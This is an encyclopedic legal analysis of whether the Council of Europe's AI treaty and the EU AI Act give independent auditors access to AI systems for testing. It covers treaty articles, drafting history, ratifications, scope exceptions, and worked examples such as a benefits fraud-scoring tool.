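# Independent auditors' access to AI systems for testing under binding AI treaties

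## What the treaty says about testing and auditors

An independent auditor of an AI system is an outside person or body that examines the system and reports on it. How much an auditor can find out depends on how much access the owner gives, and owners often want to protect trade secrets or keep outsiders away. Laws can require owners to give more access, but most of these laws are national or come from the European Union. So far, the only treaty devoted to AI that might do the same is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to keep AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, which drafted it, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

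The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states belong to it. States negotiate treaties through the Council, and each then decides whether to join. Work on the AI treaty began in 2019. The 46 members drafted it with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, while 68 representatives of civil society and industry participated as observers. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

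The treaty creates duties for its Parties, the states (and the EU) that ratify it. A company that trains a hiring model has no duty under the treaty itself, and its obligations depend on the law that each Party makes or already has. The treaty's articles give auditors no role. The explanatory report, the commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, mentions them in a single sentence about what testing may include. Most of what anyone can claim about auditors under this treaty is based on that sentence and the article it explains.

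### Testing, auditing and inspection

The treaty defines "artificial intelligence system" but not "testing", so the word has to be read in its ordinary sense of running a system and comparing its behaviour with some expectation. Suppose a city uses a model to flag benefit claims for investigation. A tester could feed it several thousand old claims whose outcomes are known, then count how often it wrongly flags claimants of different ages or nationalities.

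An audit is broader than a test. The auditor measures a system, and often the organisation around it, against stated criteria and reports a finding. Someone auditing the city's model would probably run tests of this kind, but would also ask where the training data came from, read the developer's own results and talk to the caseworkers who act on the flags. Inspection adds legal power, so an inspector, usually an official, can demand documents or entry whether or not the city agrees.

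Organisations can test and audit themselves. Internal auditors know the system well, but they answer to the management whose work they examine. An outside auditor comes from another organisation, but that doesn't guarantee independence. A consultancy that earns most of its income from one developer may not be at all independent of it.

The treaty's duty concerns testing, and a developer that runs its own tests before release, without anyone from outside the company, has tested its system in the ordinary sense of the word.

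### The duty to require testing

Article 16 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) deals with risk management. Its first paragraph obliges each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems, considering their impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The second paragraph sets requirements for these measures, such as taking account of context and severity and including monitoring and documentation. Under the last item, 16(2)(g), the measures must "require, where appropriate, testing of artificial intelligence systems" before a system is made available for first use and when it is significantly modified.

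So each Party must have a measure that requires testing, but item (g) does not specify who must test, what method to use or what counts as passing. Article 16(3) partly covers what follows a bad result, because it requires Parties to have measures that seek to ensure that adverse impacts are "adequately addressed".

The words "adopt or maintain" allow a Party to rely on law it already has. Paragraph 20 of the explanatory report also accepts non-binding guidance, and industry agreements that support self-regulation, as possible measures. This seems to conflict with item (g), because a guideline that merely recommends testing does not "require" it. On the plain words, a Party with only such a guideline would seem to fall short. The Party could cite paragraph 20 in its defence, and the outcome is not obvious.

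Most of the uncertainty comes from the phrase "where appropriate". The explanatory report assumes that Parties are "best placed" to make the regulatory choices. A Party may sort systems into risk classes by regulation, leave the assessment to the organisations responsible for the systems, or limit that assessment to categories chosen in advance. Article 1(2) somewhat constrains this discretion by requiring measures to vary with the severity and probability of harm, and Article 16 repeats the point. Few would object if a Party required testing for a model that scores asylum claims and exempted a spelling checker, but the Party would have trouble defending the reverse as appropriate.

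A Party also has to decide what "significantly modified" means. Developers change their systems all the time. A vendor may retrain a credit-scoring model every month on fresh data, replace the language model underneath a chatbot, or change only the chatbot's standing instructions. Any of these might change who gets refused a loan or what advice a person gets. Paragraph 15 of the explanatory report mentions that development work may start over after "substantial changes in the system or its intended use". This suggests that a new use for an old system could count, but Article 16(2)(g) refers only to modifying the system. A model can also go wrong without being modified, because the population it judges has changed. Item (g) doesn't cover that case, but it falls under items (d) and (e), which call for repeated risk management and for monitoring.

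Article 13 also covers testing. It calls on Parties to enable, "as appropriate", controlled environments in which developers can experiment and test under the supervision of public authorities, which regulators usually call sandboxes. This provides the outside supervisor that Article 16 lacks. But Article 13 only encourages Parties to enable sandboxes, its stated aim is to foster innovation, and a developer that stays out of the sandbox avoids this supervision.

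### The sentence on auditors

Paragraph 109 of the explanatory report is mostly about documentation and repeated risk assessments. It ends with the statement that testing "may include providing independent auditors with access to aspects of artificial intelligence systems". No example follows, and the next paragraph is about another subject.

"May include" makes auditor access optional. The text uses a stronger verb a few lines earlier, where technical documentation "should be properly drawn up and regularly updated", but uses "may" for both auditors and public reporting of adverse impacts. A Party whose law gives auditors access can still present that law as its way of carrying out item (g), and can cite the sentence against a developer who argues that auditing is different from testing. The Party could pass such a law even without this wording, since Article 22 preserves its freedom to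 grant wider protection.

The treaty does not specify who does the "providing". The developer is the natural candidate, but the organisation using the system may be the only one it is easy to enforce the law against. In the city example, the benefits office may have bought the model from a vendor abroad and receive only a score for each claim. It could then show an auditor the scores and its own files, but not the model, which it has never had.

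The sentence does not specify whom an "independent" auditor must be independent from. The developer is an obvious answer, but if the system belongs to a ministry, the government is another. A state audit office that could suitably examine a private bank's model would be less suitable for examining the ministry's. The sentence also sets no condition on who pays the auditor or what other business the auditor may have with whoever pays it. Article 26 is stricter about the national bodies that oversee compliance. It requires Parties to ensure that these bodies act "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. These bodies are part of how each Party implements the treaty, and Article 26 does not extend the same standard to a private firm or a university laboratory that audits a system.

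There is also no standard for "auditors", so a Party could license them or accept anybody with a relevant degree. One paragraph earlier, the explanatory report mentions "outside technical experts and civil society" when explaining the duty to consider the views of affected people. Those groups are included to contribute a perspective, and each Party can decide whether they could also be auditors.

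"Access" can mean permission to send questions to a system and read the answers, or it can mean having the model itself, to retrain and to examine its internal computations. An auditor can discover far more with the second kind. Access also varies in length and in the freedom to publish, from two days under a confidentiality agreement to six months with a right to report to parliament.

The last word, "aspects", confirms that part of a system is enough, but the sentence does not specify which part or who chooses it. A law could give the choice to the developer, the auditor, a regulator or a judge. A developer can offer the parts it has already cleaned up, but if the auditor chooses, the developer may have to expose trade secrets or personal data.

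Article 14, on remedies, comes closest to a binding rule on access. It requires Parties to have measures ensuring that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and "provided to bodies authorised to access that information". A Party could authorise independent auditors, which would give their access a basis in the treaty itself, but it could also authorise only its data protection authority. The article covers information about the system, which may be much less than access to the system itself.

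### What weight the explanatory report carries

The explanatory report opens with a disclaimer that it "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the treaty, "although it may facilitate the understanding" of its provisions. Council of Europe treaties usually come with such a report, and lawyers use them often, partly because they have few other sources. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the custom to the 1960s, when the organisation rejected a proposal to publish states' negotiating positions. It agreed instead that the experts who drafted a treaty would write a commentary that did not reveal who had argued for what.

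The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out how to interpret treaties. Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 32 allows the use of supplementary material, including the preparatory work, to confirm that meaning or to settle it where the words remain ambiguous or obscure. Stoyanova thinks an explanatory report may count as part of the context under Article 31 or as supplementary material under Article 32, since the negotiators prepared it together with the treaty.

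The choice between the two articles makes little practical difference to auditors. "Testing" is vague enough that an interpreter could properly consult the report under either one. According to the report, testing may include auditor access, so giving the report more weight only makes it more certain that access is optional. Any duty to grant access would have to come from the treaty's own words, and the sentence in paragraph 109 would be of modest help.

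A Party that did not require testing of any AI system, and had made no assessment to support that choice, would breach Article 16(2)(g) on almost any reading. A Party that required tests before release but not after later modifications could also be accused of a breach, unless it could explain why retesting was never appropriate. A Party cannot opt out of the provision when it joins, because Article 34 rules out reservations except one for federal states. The treaty does, however, give Parties a choice in how they deal with private companies.

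A Party's failure to give independent auditors access would not be enough on its own to show a breach of Article 16(2)(g), and neither would a law that lets developers test their own systems or limits auditors to asking a model questions. The best available complaint would rely on Article 8, which requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". If a Party relied on developers' own tests for a system that decides asylum claims, and those tests had repeatedly missed serious errors, another Party could argue that oversight was no longer adequate and cite paragraph 109 as evidence that the drafters knew of an alternative. That argument is respectable, but it depends on the facts of one system and would not produce a general right of access for auditors.

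Under Article 29, Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and no court has automatic jurisdiction. Stoyanova points out that a framework convention does not give individuals concrete rights, so a person wrongly flagged by the city's model could not use the treaty to demand an audit. The Conference of the Parties, the body in which the Parties will meet, is more likely to clarify the treaty's sentence on testing. It can recommend interpretations of the treaty's terms, and "testing" would be an obvious candidate. Its recommendations will not be binding, but according to paragraph 132 of the explanatory report, the Parties should take them into account in good faith.

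### How the wording came about

The negotiators published four drafts before the final one, in June 2022 and in February, July and December 2023. The first distinguished levels of risk, up to an "unacceptable" level that would lead to a ban. The negotiators dropped these levels early on. If they had kept them, they could have tied testing to a named level, and "where appropriate" could have referred to that level.

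The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023 gave testing a weaker position than it has now. Testing appeared at the end of item (h), as one example of the measures a Party might require after a risk had been identified. All of Article 16 was in square brackets, the usual sign that negotiators had not yet agreed on the text. By March 2024, they had given testing its own item, removed the need for an identified risk, and added the second trigger, significant modification.

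| Version | Place of testing in Article 16(2) | Governing verb | Condition | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 draft | Example within item (h), on mitigation | "shall" | "if appropriate" | Before first use |
| March 2024 draft | Separate item (g) | "should" | "where appropriate" | Before first use; on significant modification |
| Final text, 2024 | Separate item (g) | "shall" | "where appropriate" | Before first use; on significant modification |

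Treaty drafters generally use "shall" for duties and "should" for advice. The March version, found in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights* (2024), used "should" for testing, which would have left it closer to advice. The final text drops the "should", so the "shall" at the start of the paragraph applies to the whole list.

The auditor sentence underwent no such changes in the public versions. It was already at the end of paragraph 109, in its current wording, when the secretariat of the Committee of Ministers sent the draft explanatory report to the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's assembly of national parliamentarians, on 26 March 2024. Other parts of the commentary changed slightly, such as the description of the Parties as "better placed" to make regulatory choices, which became "best placed" in the final version.

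The provisions on publishing risk information became weaker during drafting, while those on testing became stronger. Item (g) of the December draft obliged Parties to require, where appropriate, publication of information about efforts to deal with risks. The final article has no such item. All that remains is a remark in paragraph 109, next to the sentence on auditors, that documentation may include public reporting of adverse impacts. An auditor's findings could therefore stay entirely private without conflicting with Article 16.

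There is no public evidence that some governments wanted mandatory audits and settled for a line in the commentary. The drafting sessions were confidential, and Stoyanova notes that states' positions on particular provisions remain unpublished. Stoyanova also reports criticism that the participation of non-members such as the United States weakened the safeguards, but cautions that any single state's influence is hard to document.

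### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

None of these duties is binding yet. Under Article 30, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, it enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. A signature alone does not count as a ratification.

Ten signatories, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, signed the treaty on the day it opened in September 2024. Eleven more had signed by the summer of 2026, most recently Albania on 15 June. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a record kept by the Dutch government, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, on 23 October 2026. No other ratification appears to have been announced by early December.

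The European Parliament consented to the EU's ratification of the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU then ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through its AI Act.

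According to the official record, the treaty is not in force: the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified it, and France has not signed it. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, wrongly says that all three had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025.

France has not signed because the EU has joined as a bloc and its member states are not to join individually. None of the 27 has signed, although Article 30 would let them and Article 27 has a rule for Parties that are also EU members. This leaves less than half of the Council of Europe's member states to provide the three ratifications required from that group. The EU's own ratification counts toward the total of five but not toward the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe.

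The treaty still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of those members have signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not. The fourth could come from the same group or from a state outside the Council of Europe. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, and other countries that took part in the negotiations, such as Australia and Mexico, may still sign.

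Even if all four arrived before the end of 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest. The Conference of the Parties would then have twelve months to adopt its rules of procedure, and the first Parties would have until spring 2029 to report on what they had done to apply the treaty to public bodies and private companies.

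## How a duty on states reaches those who build and use AI

The treaty's duty to require testing reaches a company only through domestic law, so an auditor whom the company turns away cannot rely on the treaty itself. A state bound by the treaty needs its own measure, perhaps a statute or a purchasing rule, that requires someone to test a system or let an outsider examine it. The measure must apply to a person or company that holds the system, and a regulator or court must be able to act on a refusal.

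A treaty duty can fail to reach those who build and use AI for many reasons. A government may treat the system as a matter of national security, or rely on a voluntary code for private companies. Its regulator may have the power to demand documents but not the model, which may be on a vendor's servers in a country that has not joined the treaty. Article 33 also lets federal states adjust their obligations to the division of powers in their constitutions. The central government must still comply, but where a province has sole power over welfare payments, for example, the central government need only tell the province about the treaty, give a favourable opinion of it and encourage the province to act.

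### Public authorities and their contractors

Article 3(1) of the Council of Europe treaty sets different rules for public and private activity. Under subparagraph (a), each Party must apply the treaty to the AI activities of public authorities and of "private actors acting on their behalf". The treaty's explanatory report defines "public authority" broadly to include municipalities, independent public bodies and private persons who exercise official authority. Paragraph 28 of the report extends the duty to work that an authority delegates by contract, and to public procurement. The testing duty therefore still applies when a ministry hires a company to run its model.

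The phrase "on their behalf" is hard to apply in borderline cases. Stoyanova (2025) links it to the general law of state responsibility, under which a state answers for private bodies that it empowers to exercise governmental authority and for those that act on its instructions or under its control. Stoyanova expects disputes because the meaning of "public powers" is contentious. A company that scores prisoners for a parole board under contract is fairly clearly acting for the state. A company that sells the same statistical package to parole boards and insurers probably isn't acting for either when it writes the software, though a board's use of the package would still fall under subparagraph (a).

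### Private companies and the three declarations

Subparagraph (b) places a weaker duty on states for all other private actors. Each Party must "address risks and impacts" of these actors' AI activities in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. It can do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's principles and most of its working duties, or by "taking other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at any time.

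According to Stoyanova, the earliest drafts covered AI activities by both public and private actors, defined "AI provider" and "AI user", and gave people subject to AI systems some concrete rights, including access to the relevant records. The negotiators had removed all of this by July 2023.

The choice matters for testing because Article 16 is in Chapter V. A Party that applies Chapters II to VI to companies must require them to test their systems where appropriate, and would have to explain why if it exempted every hiring tool on the market. A Party that chooses other measures can answer that it deals with hiring tools through discrimination law and never promised to require tests. Paragraph 29 of the explanatory report still requires it to do more than acknowledge a risk, but allows voluntary measures and does not require new legislation. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart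 in the end, and a Party that reads "where appropriate" loosely could reach much the same result under either.

By 23 October 2026, the Council of Europe treaty record contained three declarations on private companies:

| Declared by | Date | Choice | Domestic law named |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15 May 2026, on ratifying | Apply Chapters II to VI | AI Act; other EU law "may also apply" |
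| Norway | 5 September 2024, on signing | Apply Chapters II to VI | None |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, on signing | "Other appropriate measures" | None |

Norway made the broadest declaration, promising to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors without tying the promise to any particular law. It would still have to find or pass a law that requires testing, and an auditor would need to read that law rather than the declaration.

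The EU makes the same choice but carries it out through the AI Act, and only for companies that place systems on the EU market or make them available or use them in the EU. Any access an auditor gains from the EU's ratification therefore depends on what the Act already provides. If the Act required no test for some kind of system, another Party could ask whether the EU was applying Article 16 to it. The EU would presumably reply that testing was not appropriate in that case.

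Ukraine's declaration repeats the treaty's wording and names no measure, so the country could later adopt anything from a licensing law to a code of conduct. None of the three declarations mentions testing or auditors. Norway and Ukraine have not ratified, and for now their declarations only state what they intend to do. The other 18 signatories have no declaration in the record and can wait until they ratify to make one.

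### National security and defence

Under Article 3(2), a Party also "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. According to the explanatory report, this exemption applies to any entity that carries out such activities, so a private supplier to an intelligence agency can benefit too. The activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions, but a state could meet these conditions without admitting an independent auditor.

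The exception covers an activity only so far as it relates to national security. If an intelligence agency and a tax office use the same system, the treaty still covers the tax office's use. It also covers ordinary policing, unless national security interests are at stake. A police force could not claim the exception for using a face recognition tool to find shoplifters, but it might for using the same tool to find foreign spies. The treaty has no special procedure for challenging a government that claims the exception too freely.

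The exclusion for national defence is shorter and has no conditions. Article 3(4) puts defence matters outside the treaty's scope, in wording the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding statute. Other international law still applies to military AI, but a defence ministry has no duty under this treaty to test a targeting system.

The legal affairs committee of the Parliamentary Assembly wanted narrower exceptions to the treaty. Its rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir (2024), presented an amendment in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that would have let Parties restrict the treaty only for activities "necessary to protect" security or defence interests. The committee also proposed deleting the separate defence exclusion. Governments adopted neither change. Because the adopted text says "related" rather than "necessary", a ministry need only show a connection with national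 security, not why it needs to set aside the treaty's safeguards.

### Research and the duty to test before first use

The research exclusion is harder to interpret. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use" from the treaty, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Yet Article 16(2)(g) requires testing before a system is made available for first use, which is when the exclusion seems to apply.

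A developer could argue that the exclusion prevails, so the treaty imposes no obligations until release. This fits the words of Article 3(3), but it leaves "before making them available for first use" with almost no effect. Lawyers usually avoid interpreting one clause of a treaty in a way that nullifies another.

Testing is better understood as a condition of release. On this view, the treaty does not restrict researchers while they experiment, but a state must, where appropriate, forbid the release of an untested system. A developer who abandons a model before release does not have to test it. Paragraph 34 of the explanatory report supports this reading, stating that systems that come out of research and reach users should in principle comply with the treaty, "including in regard to their design and development".

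Alternatively, testing a finished product might not count as research. Paragraph 15 of the explanatory report lists development and testing as separate activities in a system's lifecycle, so the exclusion might end when a developer moves from development to testing. But Article 3(3) weakens this argument because it mentions testing as something that can happen within excluded research.

The "unless" clause matters in a smaller group of cases. If a bank tests an unreleased credit model on real applicants and refuses some of them loans, the test could interfere with their rights, so the treaty applies. The treaty would not normally apply to a test on old applications that affects nobody, though the use of personal data might complicate matters.

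These are all interpretations that no court has ruled on, and the Conference of the Parties does not yet exist. If testing is a condition of release, a government can cite the treaty to ask for an outside audit before a product launch, but not to put auditors in a laboratory that has no plans to release anything. Despite the exclusion, parties can still set up supervised test environments under Article 13, and under Article 25(2) they are still to exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that have arisen in research.

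### Information, oversight bodies and reports

Even where the treaty applies, an auditor needs someone with the legal power to grant access. Article 14 partly meets this need by providing for authorised bodies to receive information about AI systems that significantly affect human rights, but each Party decides which systems meet that threshold. The information must also be sufficient for affected people to contest decisions that the system made or substantially informed. The explanatory report allows exceptions for public order, security and other important public interests.

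Stoyanova criticises the threshold because human rights law generally requires a remedy for small interferences as well as large ones. The threshold also creates a practical problem for auditors. A government may need an audit to find out whether a system has significant effects, but if it assumes the effects are small, Article 14 does not oblige it to have the relevant information collected. Complaints could partly solve this problem, since several about the same tool could give an authority reason to send in an expert. Article 14 requires an effective possibility of complaining to the competent authorities, and paragraph 100 of the explanatory report says that public interest organisations may sometimes complain as well.

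Article 26 requires each country to have at least one mechanism to oversee compliance. A Party can give the task to an existing data protection authority or equality body, or set up a new body. Under the explanatory report, those overseeing compliance should have "a sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant actors in the executive and legislature, though the oversight function can sit within a government body. Stoyanova points out that the report does not mention distance from private companies. A regulator that recruits most of its technical staff from the companies it oversees might therefore meet this standard, although Article 26 also requires impartiality.

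These bodies must have the "necessary powers", but the treaty does not list any. The first draft provided for national supervisory authorities, whose procedures could have led to bans on AI systems. The negotiators dropped the possibility of bans in the next draft and later replaced "authorities" with "mechanisms". Ævarsdóttir's committee proposed a list of powers, including powers to investigate and to act on complaints, but the final text omits it. There is still a good argument that a body that cannot obtain evidence lacks the necessary powers. A government could respond that written questions are enough, and for a simple scoring formula it might be right.

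Reporting puts some pressure on governments. Under Article 24, each Party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that. These reports cover the government's measures and need not include any test results. However, the Conference of the Parties decides their format and could add a question on whether outside auditors have had access to any systems, and to which parts. A government with nothing to report would at least have to leave the answer blank for the other Parties to see.

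The Conference can also examine the effects of declarations and hold public hearings, but its recommendations are not binding. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the Conference when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. A binding rule on auditors would need either an amendment, which takes effect only after every Party has accepted it, or a separate agreement among the states that wanted the rule.

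### What HUDERIA says about outside assessors

The Council of Europe has also published guidance on assessing AI risks, *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which combines a general method with practical questions. One might have expected it to explain what independent auditors should see. The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which also negotiated the treaty, adopted the method in November 2024. The Committee of Ministers approved the questions on 25 February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's short notice *HUDERIA Model* (2026).

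HUDERIA has four elements. An organisation first looks at the system's context to identify risks, and can stop there if they are negligible. It may then consult the people affected, assess the likely harms in more detail and draw up a plan to reduce them. It should repeat the exercise as the system or its surroundings change. Public bodies and companies can both use HUDERIA, in whole or in part.

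The HUDERIA guidance has no legal effect. It is not mandatory or meant as an aid to interpreting the treaty, and the 2026 part adds that it is not a means of implementing the treaty. A lawyer therefore could not properly cite HUDERIA's recommendation of an outside review to argue that "testing" in Article 16 includes one.

HUDERIA does recommend outside review in some cases. If a developer uses techniques that nobody has validated for a similar purpose, it calls for extra controls, such as closer human oversight, "independent expert review" or a supervised pilot. It treats inadequate evaluation as a risk in itself, warning that a system may be less reliable, fair and safe without transparent processes, "including external peer review and independent expert evaluation". It also suggests bringing in specialist outside consultants, such as human rights lawyers, and advises assessment teams to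 include people with technical and non-technical backgrounds.

Several of its questions concern whether an audit would be possible at all, including the risk that nobody can trace where the training data came from, or that the labelling process is closed to "audit, oversight and review". For systems that take or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights, the suggested design features include traceability and auditability. These preparations are useful because an auditor with full access to a benefits model could still learn little about its training data if the developer had kept no records.

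HUDERIA, however, has no rule on access. It does not specify whether an independent expert should see the model or only its results, who should choose the expert, or what should happen if a supplier refuses. It also sets no standard for the expert's independence. Further material planned for 2026 was to include a section on roles and responsibilities, which would be a natural place to address some of these points.

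### The argument over discretion

Critics of the treaty mostly object to how much it leaves to governments. Ævarsdóttir's committee called the separate treatment of private companies "a significant loophole", because companies develop and use many AI systems. Ævarsdóttir also complained that the drafting group settled some of the final compromises on scope too late for the wider negotiating committee to analyse them properly. The full Assembly approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024 but regretted the imbalance between public and private actors, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*.

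Stoyanova makes a broader criticism, arguing that the treaty does not really supply the more concrete human rights obligations for AI that the study preceding the negotiations had called for. Article 4, for example, requires Parties to make AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations but does little to explain what those obligations involve. Stoyanova does not think every general provision is weak, however. Exceptions in the EU's AI Act can let a system avoid being classed as high-risk, which cannot happen under the treaty because it does not sort systems by risk.

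The explanatory report attributes the treaty's flexibility to the differences between legal systems and the extremely wide variety of uses of AI. It also lets Parties consider how much companies can cope with, since a five-person firm would struggle with the paperwork expected of a large bank. According to Stoyanova, the study that preceded the negotiations argued that detailed rules could be premature, that states would join a looser treaty more readily, and that rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Even Ævarsdóttir's committee accepted that a treaty for countries with such different traditions needed some general wording.

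These are good reasons not to write a test method into a treaty, since the method could be out of date before the fifth ratification. They are less persuasive as reasons to leave out auditors. A short clause could have required Parties to let a competent, independent person examine high-risk public systems, and left the choice of person and method to national law. Such a clause might have discouraged some states from signing. But two years after the treaty opened for signature, only the EU has ratified it, so the looser text has not brought quick acceptance either.

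### A fraud-scoring tool, a hiring tool and an unreleased model

Suppose the treaty is in force for a country whose national benefits agency buys a fraud-scoring tool from a company. The tool scores each claim from 0 to 100, and caseworkers suspend payment and investigate when the score is above 80. The agency is a public authority, so Article 3(1)(a) covers its use of the tool. The government could hardly argue that testing is inappropriate, because a false alarm may leave a family without money for weeks. HUDERIA mentions tools that look for wrongly paid benefits and warns that mistakes often affect people in vulnerable situations.

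The government must therefore require a test, but it can decide who carries it out. A sensible law would require both the company and the agency to test the tool, because the company knows the model, while the agency has the claims and knows what its caseworkers do with the scores. Suppose the company tested the tool on another country's claims and found few errors, but many claimants in this country do seasonal work and the tool mistakes their uneven incomes for fraud. The company's test would miss the problem, and the agency would find it only by running the tool on its own past claims.

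The company might reply that the tool's "first use" was years ago in the other country, so no new test is due. The treaty does not specify whether "first use" means first use anywhere or first use by each new customer. Article 16(2)(a) requires measures to take account of a system's context and intended use, which favours a new test here, but a clear domestic rule would be safer than relying on that argument.

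An auditor would need permission from more than one organization. The agency can open its own records, within the limits of data protection law, but it can give the auditor access to the model only if it holds a copy or its contract gives it that right. The best time to secure that right is before the purchase, when the agency can still refuse to buy without an audit clause. Afterwards, access depends on the company's willingness to cooperate or on a law that compels it to. The oversight body under Article 26 could demand access and bring the auditor as its expert if domestic law gave it each of those powers. If the company is abroad, the treaty's duty of cooperation may help the two governments share information, but it doesn't expressly oblige the other government to inspect the company.

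If a supermarket chain buys a similar tool to rank job applicants, the government's declaration matters because the chain is a private actor. Under a declaration like Norway's, the government must require testing of such tools where appropriate. Under one like the EU's, the AI Act would apply. Under one like Ukraine's, the government might choose an industry code in which employers promise to check their own tools. The chain and its supplier could invite an auditor in all three cases, but domestic law would determine whether anyone could make them do so. If a recruitment firm used the same tool to fill civil service posts under a government contract, Article 3(1)(a) would apply again, and the declaration would no longer matter.

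Finally, suppose a private company has trained a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and only its own researchers use it. The declaration matters here too, but the research exclusion may take the model outside the treaty whatever the declaration contains. The exclusion would not cover a trial that could interfere with people's rights, such as letting the model contact members of the public under a false identity. Once the company prepares to release the model, the government may have to require a test, though it could accept one the company runs itself.

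The company might also use the model internally without releasing it. The treaty does not define "made available for use". If the model screened the company's job applicants, a government would have a strong argument that it was in use. The argument would be weaker if the model only helped researchers write code for its successor, because the company could call that development. In that case an auditor would need the company's consent or a domestic law that goes further than the treaty, which Article 22 allows.

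## Outside examination under the EU's AI Act

The EU plans no new law to carry out the treaty. It will implement the treaty "exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law, under Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). (The Council of the European Union, made up of member states' ministers, is separate from the Council of Europe.) The AI Act is a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, so whether an outsider may examine an AI system in the EU depends mostly on the Act.

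The Council's list of other relevant laws covers discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and defective products. Some of these laws give authorities their own powers. A data protection authority, for example, can already audit how an organisation handles personal data, whether or not it uses AI.

Member states have limited room to demand more. The Council describes the Act's rules as "generally based on full harmonisation", which means that a member state cannot normally add its own conditions for selling the systems the Act covers. A national law requiring outside audits of every seller of credit-scoring software would probably conflict with EU law, even though the treaty allows wider protection. A government could still require audits in its own purchasing contracts. Much the same would apply if member states joined the treaty themselves, which the Council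 keeps open as a fallback. If the EU cannot get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside it.

Article 9 of the Act covers most of what the treaty's testing duty requires. The provider of a high-risk system, the company or body that develops it and puts it on the market, must test it before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which roughly matches the treaty's second trigger. The provider runs the tests, and whether anyone else checks them depends on the kind of system.

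### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it reaches the EU market, to check that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43 provides two main routes. In the first, internal control, the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The second route, set out in Annex VII, involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments.

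Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. For seven of them, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration, the provider must use internal control. This procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. A company may still hire an auditor, but the auditor's opinion has no formal role in the procedure.

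The remaining area is biometrics, which covers remote identification, sorting people by their physical traits, and emotion recognition. A provider of one of these systems may choose either route if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU accepts as showing compliance) or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. The standards are late, so notified bodies may at first have more biometric systems to assess.

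The provider may choose any notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. But if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority (a public body that enforces product rules) acts as the notified body.

Notified bodies also examine AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The AI Act's requirements become part of the assessment under those laws, and the notified body gets the same access to data and models as under Annex VII. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law commonly called the digital omnibus. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these product assessments must now also cover the quality management system and include periodic audits. Some manufacturers can still avoid an outside assessment by applying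 harmonised standards that cover everything the Act requires. The omnibus also moved machinery out of this group, so most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in industrial robots, for example.

### What a notified body may see

Suppose a company wants to sell a camera system that recognises banned fans at a stadium, and must have it examined by an outside organisation, called a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the company to send that body its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system. The company must also declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

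The body examines the documents and, "where relevant, and limited to what is necessary", gets full access to the training, validation and testing data sets. If appropriate, it gets this access through an API, a connection that lets outside software query the company's systems. In the stadium example, the body could check whether the company had trained the system on enough faces of older people or of people with dark skin.

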